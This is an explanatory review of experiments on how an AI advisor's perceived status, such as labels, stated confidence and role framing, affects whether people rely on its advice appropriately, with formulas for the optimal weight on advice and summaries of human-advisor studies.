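# How an AI Advisor's Perceived Status Affects Whether People Rely on It Appropriately

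## What status, advice and calibrated reliance mean

Research on advice-taking studies how people use other people's opinions when making their own decisions. People move further towards an opinion when they believe an expert holds it, whether or not the opinion is any better. A growing share of the experiments use an AI system as the advisor. An AI system has no diploma or seniority, so its status depends largely on how a developer, an employer or on-screen text presents it.

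Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested one such line of text on physicians. The participants, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, each looked at eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. One group read that the suggestions came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the other that they came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the source had a track record "on par with experts in the field". Human experts had actually prepared all the suggestions, and two of the eight that each physician saw were deliberately wrong.

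The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The experiment detected no difference in the accuracy of their diagnoses, so the label changed their opinion of the advice without visibly changing how they used it. Wrong advice did harm under either label, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

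### The judge-advisor experiment

Most measurements of advice-taking come from a procedure that researchers trace to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). It divides a decision between two roles. The *judge* makes the final decision, and the *advisor* offers an opinion on it. A typical round runs as follows:

1. The judge answers a question alone. Usually the answer is a number, such as the distance between two cities.
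2. The judge sees the advisor's answer to the same question, often with a few words about who the advisor is.
3. The judge answers again, free to keep the first answer, adopt the advice or settle somewhere in between. Some experimenters pay for accuracy.

An experimenter can keep the question and the advice the same and change only the brief description of the advisor. If judges in one group then shift their answers further toward the advice than judges in the other, the description is the likely cause.

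The usual measure of that movement is the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge first answers 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 120. The judge has moved 20 of the 60 units that separated the two opinions, which gives a weight of 20/60, or 0.33. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it outright scores 1, and one who splits the difference scores 0.5. When Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets built on this measure, the average came out below a half. Researchers call the underlying tendency *egocentric discounting*: people give their own first answer more weight than its accuracy warrants. (How much weight a given piece of advice deserves depends on how accurate judge and advisor are, and takes some theory to work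 out.)

The weight measures only how much the advice influenced the judge. In the example, it is 0.33 regardless of the true value. If the true value is 150, the judge's move from 100 to 120 cuts the error from 50 to 30, but if the true value is 90, the same move triples the error from 10 to 30.

The formula also misses some of the influence of advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six estimation experiments in which judges often kept their first answer when the advice was close to it, yet became more confident in it. A judge who says 100, hears 103 and stays at 100 has given the advice a weight of zero but still used it as reassurance.

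Many experiments with AI advisors ask for a yes or a no, so researchers can't calculate what fraction of the distance toward the advice a person moved. Instead, they count how often people's final decisions agree with the AI (the agreement rate), or how often people who first disagreed change their minds (the switch rate). The two rates can differ widely. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), about 300 people played student support staff and predicted which students would drop out, with help from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Their decisions agreed with the AI 73% of the time. But when participants had answered first and the AI contradicted them, they switched only 35% of the time. Much of the agreement occurred because participants and the AI happened to reach the same prediction from the same grades.

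Researchers can measure the switch rate only if people give a first answer, and asking for one may change their behaviour. In the same experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted wrong predictions more often than people who saw the prediction at once. Earlier work had found the opposite. Results from judge-advisor experiments therefore may not fully apply to workplaces where the AI's answer is visible from the start.

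### Where an advisor's status comes from

*Perceived status* is the standing a person attributes to an advisor. Experimenters have three main ways of raising or lowering it.

*Described expertise* is what the judge learns in advance about the advisor's competence, such as a profession, a track record, or the label "novice". Bailey and colleagues note that some studies call the advisor an expert, some describe the advisor neutrally as a fellow participant, and some present the advice as the average of many people's answers, which suggests quality without naming an expert. In the X-ray experiment, both advisors had the same claimed track record, so the experiment compared a machine with a person of equal advertised skill.

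*Expressed confidence* comes with the advice itself, as a percentage, a phrase such as "almost certainly", or an unhedged tone. Unlike a job title, it can change from one answer to the next, so it can help people with *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, provided that the advisor is right more often when it sounds surer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that people who see the same kind of output on every case have no basis for following it on one case and overriding it on the next. A truthful title can help a judge set a sensible general level of deference, but it applies equally to good and bad suggestions, so it cannot help sort them.

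*Assigned role or rank* is the advisor's place in a team or hierarchy, such as "assistant" or "senior reviewer". Rank sets an expectation about who should defer to whom, but it doesn't necessarily imply skill at the task.

Outside the laboratory, these cues come mixed together, and some are in the wording of the advice. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote the same financial recommendations in three styles. One was neutral and analytical like an AI, one structured and principled like a certified planner, and one chatty like a forum post. They showed these texts to 285 American adults with the matching label, a false label or no label. Readers who saw no label preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten scales. An expert's label also raised the AI-style text's overall quality rating by about half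 a standard deviation compared with no label. The study measured ratings and stated intentions, and no participant had money at stake. Its results still show that changing only the label leaves some signs of status in the text.

*Role framing* applies these cues to an AI together. The same system, giving the same answers, can appear as a *tool* ("the software output is…"), as a *peer* (a teammate or companion with a name and a view of its own), or as an *authority* whose judgement people in the organisation normally accept. Role framing concerns only presentation, so a hospital may present an AI as an authority and still leave every diagnosis formally to the physician.

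### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated reliance

*Reliance* is what people do with advice, and whether they do it well depends on both whether the advice was right and whether they followed it. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, 240 people judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with an AI verdict that was right in exactly three quarters of cases. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with a written explanation. The table shows how often the advice was right or wrong and followed or not, as a share of all decisions, first for the verdict alone and then for the fullest display.

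| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Calibrated reliance: 50.8%, then 58.0% | Under-reliance: 24.2%, then 17.0% |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: 14.1%, then 16.1% | Calibrated reliance: 10.9%, then 8.9% |

With the fuller display, correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants had become more willing to agree with the advisor rather than better at judging its verdicts. They accepted more of the right verdicts (77%, up from 68%) and caught fewer of the wrong ones (35%, down from 44%). The fall in caught errors is statistically uncertain, but there is no sign of improvement. Because the advisor was right three times in four, agreeing more often raised the share of correct decisions. A participant who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75%, better than any group in the experiment.

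The table sorts single decisions by how they turned out, so it can classify a sensible choice as over-reliance. For example, a physician who follows a system with a record of 95 right answers in 100 lands in the over-reliance cell when the system happens to be wrong. *Calibrated reliance* in the full sense means following advice when it is likely to beat one's own judgment and rejecting it when it is not. This is a pattern over many decisions, so it can't be established from a single one.

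Much of the literature uses the term "appropriate reliance" instead, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which scored final decisions much as the table does. Another ten also considered the person's first answer, so that they could exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Under this stricter measure, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses, over-reliance means giving up a right first answer for wrong advice. Over-reliance figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

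### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for reliance

*Trust* is what people feel or say about an advisor. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, which is easy to run but may not predict behaviour.

Trust scores predict reliance only weakly. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, they correlated at 0.25 with both agreement and switching, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the differences in how often people went along with the AI. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier work on automation and found a low average correlation. A report on military aviators from the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory concluded that self-reported trust is not enough to predict their use of automation. The highest recent correlation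 is probably the 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which would account for about 18%. That result looks fragile, because the correlation was negative within the separate conditions of the experiment.

People's trust in an advisor sometimes does not match how they use its advice. The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from CHEST-AI, but the label did not change their diagnoses. In a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labelled as AI, but their ratings of it barely changed. Students in an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. The study attributes this to social factors that favour the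 AI and have little to do with how reliable its answers are.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after chatting with a language model (an AI system trained to produce text), with another person, or with nobody. Average donations were £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, with no reliable difference between the groups, although participants rated the language model as far more trustworthy than the human advisor, by 0.92 standard deviations. The similar donations are weak evidence about whether people relied on the two advisors equally, because when advisors named a sum, both kinds named almost the same one, about £36, and following either would have led to a similar donation. Still, a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have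 expected an effect on behaviour that the study did not find.

The mismatch can arise because people have to use a system they dislike, or because their willingness to follow advice also depends on the stakes and on how sure they are of themselves. But even a perfect correlation between trust scores and reliance would not show whether reliance was calibrated. People typically fill in a trust questionnaire at the end of the session, giving one score for the whole system. That score could at best predict how much advice a person follows, while calibrated reliance depends on which pieces of advice they follow. Two people with identical trust scores and agreement rates can differ completely in the pieces they follow.

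### Where a person is supposed to check an AI

*Human oversight* is any arrangement in which a person has the job of catching and stopping an AI system's errors. Spillner and colleagues distinguish between people who make decisions with an AI's advice and supervisors who watch the AI's own decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Supervision is more common where the AI is more accurate than the person. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, the supervisor can improve on its decisions only by recognising the five errors.

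If a presentation makes people follow advice more often, they will accept more of those five. Making them follow it less often does not solve the problem by itself. Across all displays in the used-car experiment, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one.

Status cues are routinely present in this kind of work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey study of how software developers review AI-written code, lists the AI tool's reputation and the expertise of the colleague who prompted it as possible grounds for trust. Both may be fair guides to the average quality of submitted code, but they are the same for every change that colleague submits with that tool, so they don't help a reviewer tell which change has a bug.

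## Theory: how much weight advice deserves and why status changes it

How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the judge. For numerical estimates, an exact formula gives this weight and shows when raising the advisor's status helps or harms the judge.

### The best weight on a numerical estimate

Suppose a judge and an advisor estimate the same quantity. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Their errors are also independent, so the advisor's error on a question gives no clue to the judge's. Call the standard deviation (the typical size) of the judge's errors J and that of the advisor's errors A. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the average squared error of the final answer, known as its error variance, is:

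error variance = (1 − w)²J² + w²A²

A higher weight shrinks the first term, which comes from the judge's errors, and enlarges the second, which comes from the advisor's. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −2(1 − w)J² + 2wA² = 0. Solving for w gives:

best weight = J² / (J² + A²)

The best weight on advice is therefore the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and advisor's error variances. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same formula by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely. Averaging the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, is best only if the judge and advisor are equally accurate.

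If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and an advisor's have one of 10, the best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The error variance is then 80, lower than for the judge alone (400) or the advisor alone (100), because the two sets of errors partly cancel. At a weight of 0.5, the variance is 125. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the typical average weight in earlier experiments, and at that weight the variance is 205.

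Now suppose that a company calls its advisor an expert although the advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 40. A judge who believes the label and gives the advice a weight of 0.8 ends up with an error variance of 1,040, compared with 400 if they had ignored the advice. Even this advisor could have been useful, since the variance would have been 320 at the correct weight of 0.2.

The cost of a wrong weight follows a simple rule:

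error variance = lowest possible variance + (w − best weight)² × (J² + A²)

Advice therefore improves on the judge's own answer as long as its weight stays below twice the best weight. That limit is 0.4 for the poor advisor. For the good advisor it is above 1, so even a judge who adopts the advice outright does better than alone. This makes exaggerating a good advisor's status fairly harmless, while exaggerating a poor advisor's status can leave the judge worse off than with no advice.

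Judges rarely know either standard deviation and have to guess how the two compare. In the example with the false expert, the advisor's error variance was four times the judge's, but the judge treated it as a quarter of their own, an error by a factor of 16. Smaller mistakes matter less. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that if the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting the answers by perceived accuracy is more accurate than averaging them equally, even when the judge over- or underestimates the gap by 50%. Equal averaging is safer when the two are close in ability or the judge has little idea who is better.

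The formula can be used to judge how people actually weigh advice. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the share of blue in a display of blue and orange dots, see a machine's recommendation, answer again and then learn the true share. At first the recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. Given the size of the participants' own errors, this advice deserved a weight of roughly 0.95, but they gave it 0.57. Later the recommendations were within 10 points and deserved a weight of roughly 0.3, and participants gave them 0.32. The deserved weights are approximate because they rest on group averages. Participants responded to accuracy without any status label, but greatly underweighted the more accurate advice.

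### When judge and advisor make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. A blurred X-ray could mislead a radiologist and an AI in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors is r, the two formulas become:

error variance = (1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

best weight = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

The best weight is still 0.5 if, and only if, the two parties are equally accurate, however strongly their errors correlate. But correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. If each party's errors have a standard deviation of 20, and so a variance of 400, averaging their answers lowers the variance to 200 when the errors are independent but only to 380 when they correlate at 0.9.

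When the judge and advisor differ in accuracy, a positive correlation between their errors means the more accurate one deserves even more weight. At a correlation of 0.5, the good advisor in the example deserves a weight of 1 and the poor advisor a weight of 0. The less accurate party's errors are then the other's errors plus extra noise, so the less accurate answer adds no information. Bednarik and Schultze's conclusion that a judge should never completely ignore advice holds only if the errors are independent.

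People and AI systems seem to share errors. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI was wrong and one person working alone was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time. Cases that fool the AI tend to fool people too, so agreement with an AI is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent parties.

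### What an average weight conceals

Judges can reach the same average weight on advice in different ways. A judge who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it fully on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, and so does one who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time. With the good advisor, the first judge has an error variance of 310 if the choice of when to adopt the advice is random, while the second has an error variance of 205.

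People often either keep their own estimate or adopt the advisor's completely. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick that Bednarik and Schultze cite, judges chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of cases and averaged them in about a fifth. If a new label raises the average weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.5, everyone may have moved a little further toward the advice on each question, or a fifth of answers may have switched from complete rejection to complete adoption.

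The usual treatment of extreme values can also make people seem to either ignore advice or adopt it fully when they do neither. A judge who answers 50, sees advice of 51 and moves a slider to 52 gets a weight of 2. Researchers commonly count any weight above 1 as 1 and any weight below 0 as 0. In Love and colleagues' experiment, 26% of weights fell outside this range, probably in large part because participants could not place the slider exactly. Cutting them off produced peaks at 0 and 1 that were absent from the raw data. In Soll and Larrick's data, only 4.6% of weights fell outside the range, so the peaks there were probably mostly real.

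Love and colleagues suggest plotting how far a person moved against how far away the advice was, and using the slope of the line as the measure. A slip of the hand then counts as a small deviation from the line instead of an extreme weight.

### Two rates for yes-or-no advice

If a judge and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the judge either switches or stays. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore propose two separate rates:

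- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

These are the rates at which people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse.

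Neither rate means much alone, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was right on half of the reviews they saw. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict accepted 29.6% of right advice and rejected 71.9% of wrong advice. They therefore accepted 28.1% of wrong advice, almost the same share as for right advice, so the 71.9% gives little sign that they could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way.

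A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. They accepted 38.9% of right advice and 30.6% of wrong advice. The gap suggests they could partly tell the two apart, though the statistical evidence for the rise in accepting right advice is borderline.

Another scheme also includes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and sorts all outcomes by whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful. Raees and Papangelis found it in two of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It can be confusing alongside the other schemes, because switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance", which most researchers would call appropriate reliance.

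### Discrimination and readiness to follow

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that determine how much right and wrong advice a person accepts. Each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is, and they accept the advice if that impression is above some threshold. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. *Discrimination* is how far apart the impressions from right and wrong advice are, and *readiness to follow* is how low the person sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes them accept more right advice and more wrong advice.

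A status label that is the same for every piece of advice can change only readiness. The table shows what happens in 100 disagreements if the judge has no discrimination and a label raises the share of advice the judge follows from 50% to 80%.

| AI is right in | Judge follows | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 50% | 35 | 15 | 50 |
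| 70 of 100 | 80% | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 40 of 100 | 50% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 | 80% | 32 | 12 | 44 |

The label raises accuracy if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements and lowers it if the AI is right in fewer.

Whether people should follow an AI when they disagree with it depends on how accurate they are themselves. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the user's. It will be right in about 70% of its disagreements with a novice who is right 63% of the time, but in only about 40% of those with a specialist who is right 86% of the time. A label that makes both users more willing to follow the AI therefore helps the novice and harms the specialist.

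Better discrimination, by contrast, improves accuracy even if people follow advice just as often. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the judge still follows it 50 times, but it is right in 42 of those, correct answers rise from 50 to 64. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate the range of possible accuracy across all recommendations, including those the person would have agreed with anyway. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones the person follows. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong would average 58%. A person who follows fewer than 80% of the recommendations of a 90%-accurate AI will do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose.

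Real judges seem to fall short on both counts. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, so they showed some discrimination. But the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. In 100 disagreements, these people would get about 52 answers right, against 62 for someone who always accepted the advice. If a label lowered their threshold until they accepted 60% of right advice, with the same discrimination they would also accept about 43% of wrong advice. They would then get about 59 answers right, even though they would catch far fewer of the AI's errors.

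Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, express both failures as lost payoff. They compare three scores:

1. the score of an ideal judge, who knows in which kinds of case the AI is the better bet and follows it in exactly those;
2. the score of an ideal judge who must follow the AI as often as the real person does, but can choose the best cases for it;
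3. the real person's score.

The gap between the first two scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following advice too often or too seldom. The gap between the last two is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following advice in the wrong cases. Both losses concern only cases where the person and the AI disagree.

Suppose that 60 of 100 disagreements are routine cases, of which the AI gets 54 right, and 40 are unusual ones, of which it gets 16 right. An ideal judge follows the AI only on the routine cases and gets 78 right. A person who follows it at random 80% of the time gets 62 right on average. An ideal judge who had to follow it 80 times would do so on all the routine cases and 20 of the unusual ones, and would get 74 right. The person's reliance loss is therefore 4 correct answers (78 − 74), and the discrimination loss is 12 (74 − 62).

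Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them more or less trusting overall would have helped little.

Discrimination loss can be misleading because it depends on how often the person follows advice. If the person in the example had followed at random only 50% of the time, the loss would have been 20. It drops to 12 at 80% and to zero when the person always follows, although the person gets no better at telling when to follow. A label that raises readiness can therefore reduce discrimination loss without improving discrimination, so the measure is fair only for comparing groups that follow about equally often.

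Researchers also apply signal detection theory to the underlying task rather than to the decision to accept advice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who received an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, but were no better at telling whether it was. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed. Accuracy was about the same with and without the AI, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the shift towards false positives.

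An advisor's stated confidence can change from answer to answer, so it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A fixed title could help people tell them apart only indirectly, for example if someone who learns that the AI is good starts to overrule it only when very sure of the answer.

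### Five explanations for status effects

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people follow advice more readily when the advisor has higher status. These explanations can hold at the same time, but they lead to different predictions about when a status label will matter.

The simplest account is that people treat status as a *cue to accuracy*. A judge who doesn't know how large an advisor's errors are can reasonably take a professional title as evidence that they are small, and under the formula for the best weight, the judge should then follow the advice more. On this account, status effects go wrong only when the cue misleads. That may happen often with language models, which can imitate the outward signs of expertise. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists citations, structured answers and assertive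 phrasing among the features that make a model look authoritative whether or not it is right.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, provide some support. They showed people advice that a computer had generated from their own first answers, always six to nine points away, so the advice carried no information. Participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an AI than from a fellow online worker (0.57 against 0.45) when each was described as having outscored most earlier participants. They also gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from a group of experienced experts than from an algorithm built from online workers' answers (0.58 against 0.45). Participants also rated each advisor's expertise, the information it offered, how much they identified with it and the authority of its position. Only the expertise ratings fully accounted for the effect of the labels.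 But participants gave these ratings after deciding how far to move their answers toward the advice, so some may have rated an advisor as expert because they had just followed it. The labels also differed mainly in competence, so any effects of the other three factors would have been hard to detect.

If status works as a cue to accuracy, it should lose its influence once people have better evidence, such as a long record of the advisor's past answers or outcome feedback. A title from an unrelated field should have no effect.

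*Social deference* means going along with an advisor because of the advisor's standing. In studies of persuasion, the related idea of source credibility covers a speaker's apparent expertise and honesty. Apparent expertise is hard to separate from a cue to accuracy. Rank is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can assign it by lot and tell everyone so. If people still follow the "senior" advisor more, accuracy can't be the reason. Deference should also be stronger when the advisor or colleagues will see the final answer than when the answer is private.

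A high-status advisor may also *save effort*, by giving the judge a reason to stop checking. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more time or attention than people have, they may accept a model's output without verifying it. Raees and Papangelis add that people weigh the effort of thinking against what a correct answer is worth. They are less likely to over-rely on an AI when writing an email to their boss than when classifying the mood of a tweet. If so, status should matter most under time pressure and when checking is laborious. People should also spend less time examining a high-status advisor's advice, and miss errors they would easily have spotted had they looked. This prediction is more worrying than a lower threshold for following advice, because a judge who stops looking at the evidence becomes less able to tell good advice from bad as well as readier to follow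 it.

*Shifted responsibility* means following a high-status advisor to reduce one's own blame for a mistake. A physician who wrongly follows a respected system has a better excuse than one who wrongly overrules it. If this drives status effects, they should grow when someone else will review the decision and accept "the expert advised it" as a defence, and disappear when the judge carries all the blame regardless. Raising the stakes can help separate this explanation from saved effort. If mistakes become more serious and the advisor still provides an excuse, judges who want to avoid blame should rely on status more, while judges who want to avoid work should check the advice more and rely on status less.

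This may apply less to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as typically unintentional rather than an attempt to offload responsibility. Berger and colleagues also note that an algorithm, unlike a human expert, can't be held legally accountable, which might make an AI less useful than a senior colleague for deflecting blame. That could change if an employer requires staff to use the AI, since the blame would then pass to the employer.

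The last explanation is *attribution of a mind*. People may follow an AI more readily if they think it understands their situation or means well. Ibrahim and colleagues report that human-like language, such as follow-up questions and expressions of empathy, affects how competent and trustworthy a model seems to people. An experimenter could isolate this effect by giving the same advice in impersonal and human-like language while holding constant the AI's stated accuracy, its rank, the effort needed to check the advice and who is blamed for mistakes. If attribution of a mind matters, people should follow the human-like version more, and the increase should be largest among those who come to see the AI as having understanding or intentions. The increase should also be larger for personal or moral advice, where understanding seems relevant, than for counting dots.

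## Experiments with human advisors: expertise, confidence and rank

Researchers studied how people use advice from other people for decades before they studied advice from AI. Bailey and colleagues pooled 53 articles from this work, covering 129 data sets, 17,296 participants and 346 measurements of how much weight people gave to advice. On average, participants moved 39% of the way from their first answer to the advice. They moved about 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice.

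### How much an advisor's description matters

These three percentages mostly come from different experiments with different questions. At most about 30 of the 129 data sets included two or more kinds of description, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gaps. Bailey and colleagues checked two possible explanations, whether the question had a single correct answer and whether the experimenter paid for accuracy. Each predicted the weight on advice when tested alone, but when both were included in one statistical model with the advisor's description, only the description still predicted it.

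The real quality of the advice may also have mattered. Bailey and colleagues write that perceived accuracy uniquely predicted advice-taking and actual accuracy did not, but they left actual accuracy out of the combined model because they could code it for only 35% of the measurements. When they tested actual accuracy alone, it did predict how much weight people gave the advice. Advisors with impressive descriptions may have given better advice, and the analysis can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the advice's quality.

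Published results may also exaggerate the effect of a good description, since striking findings are easier to publish. Bailey and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a method for estimating which studies are missing from lopsidedness in the published results and recalculating the average with them included.

| Description suggests | Pooled weight | Corrected weight (95% interval) | Missing studies added |
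|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 (0.36 to 0.47) | 8 |
| Neutral quality | 0.37 | 0.36 (0.33 to 0.39) | 2 |
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.36) | 2 |

The correction cuts the advantage of a high-quality description over a neutral one from 11 percentage points to 5. It is unclear how far to trust this correction. A second test found significant lopsidedness in the data as a whole but not in any of the three groups, and there is no corrected figure for the overall weight of 0.39. An impressive description probably makes people follow advice more, but the effect may be only half as large as in the uncorrected averages.

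Bailey and colleagues' combined model showed a difference between how judges treat low-quality and neutral advisors (p = 0.037), although they conclude that judges treat the two alike. After correction, an advisor described as low-quality loses 7 points and one described as high-quality gains 5. The intervals are too wide to tell which effect is larger.

The weight people gave to advice varied widely. It averaged 0.11 in one German experiment on estimating calories and 0.75 in another, where children with an average age under five decided how much to feed animals. Chance in the selection of participants accounted for less than 1% of the variation among the measurements, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between experiments and between conditions within them.

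The type of question could matter more than the advisor's description. When the description was neutral, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. When the description suggested high or low quality, the type of question made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that people who doubt their own knowledge rely on any advisor unless they have a better reason to accept or ignore the advice.

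### Why people discount advice

We can call egocentric discounting a mistake only if we know how much weight the advice deserved. An experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) comes close to establishing this. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, they then saw an estimate drawn at random from a pool of 50 from earlier participants, identified only by a letter, and answered again. They earned a bonus for each final answer with a smaller error than average.

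In Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, judges and advisors came from much the same population. Neither had an advantage on average, so giving the advice a weight of about 0.5 would have been a good general rule. The student judges gave it an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Even this limited use of a random student's opinion reduced their error by about 20%.

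Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons behind their own answer but can't see the advisor's, so their own answer seems better supported. Participants who knew more about history discounted the advice more, as this explanation predicts, but that is weak evidence for it, because people who know more should also give a random student's answer less weight. The explanation also suggests that a judge who can't see an advisor's reasons may take the advisor's title as a sign that good reasons exist.

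There are competing explanations for why people discount advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. Some of these suggest that people don't realise how much averaging reduces error, and others that people resist advice they never asked for or worry that changing their answer will make them look incompetent. Discounting shrinks when judges take an outsider's perspective on the problem, which fits Yaniv's account, since an outsider has no special access to either side's reasons.

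Discounting advice could also be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, acknowledges that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too easily can be very harmful in the rest of their lives. A student in an experiment knows that the experimenter has no reason to lie about the Suez Canal, but may still apply the caution that works with salespeople. On this view, a weight of 0.27 is weak evidence of how well people judge advisors they are sure are honest.

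People also give less weight to advice the further it is from their own answer. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students to estimate 24 historical dates and gave them two, four or eight other people's estimates of each. The students relied on the estimates closest to their own and largely ignored distant ones. Ignoring outliers can improve accuracy, but only if the judge drops the estimates furthest from the group's consensus. When a judge's first answer is badly wrong, good advice will be far from it, so judges who compare advice with their own answer tend to reject the advice that would correct them.

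### Expertise that judges read about and expertise they experience

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave participants low, medium or high training on a judgment task, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. All participants took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the wider the gap in experience, the more they took. This pattern roughly matches the formula for the best weight.

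Even experienced judges took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer attribute this to a reluctance to reject help completely, but it may also have been good judgment, since advice from a less accurate advisor can still deserve some weight. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. A desire for accuracy doesn't seem to explain this, because importance alone doesn't change how much weight on the advice gives the smallest error. Harvey and Fischer propose that the judges wanted to share responsibility for a possible mistake.

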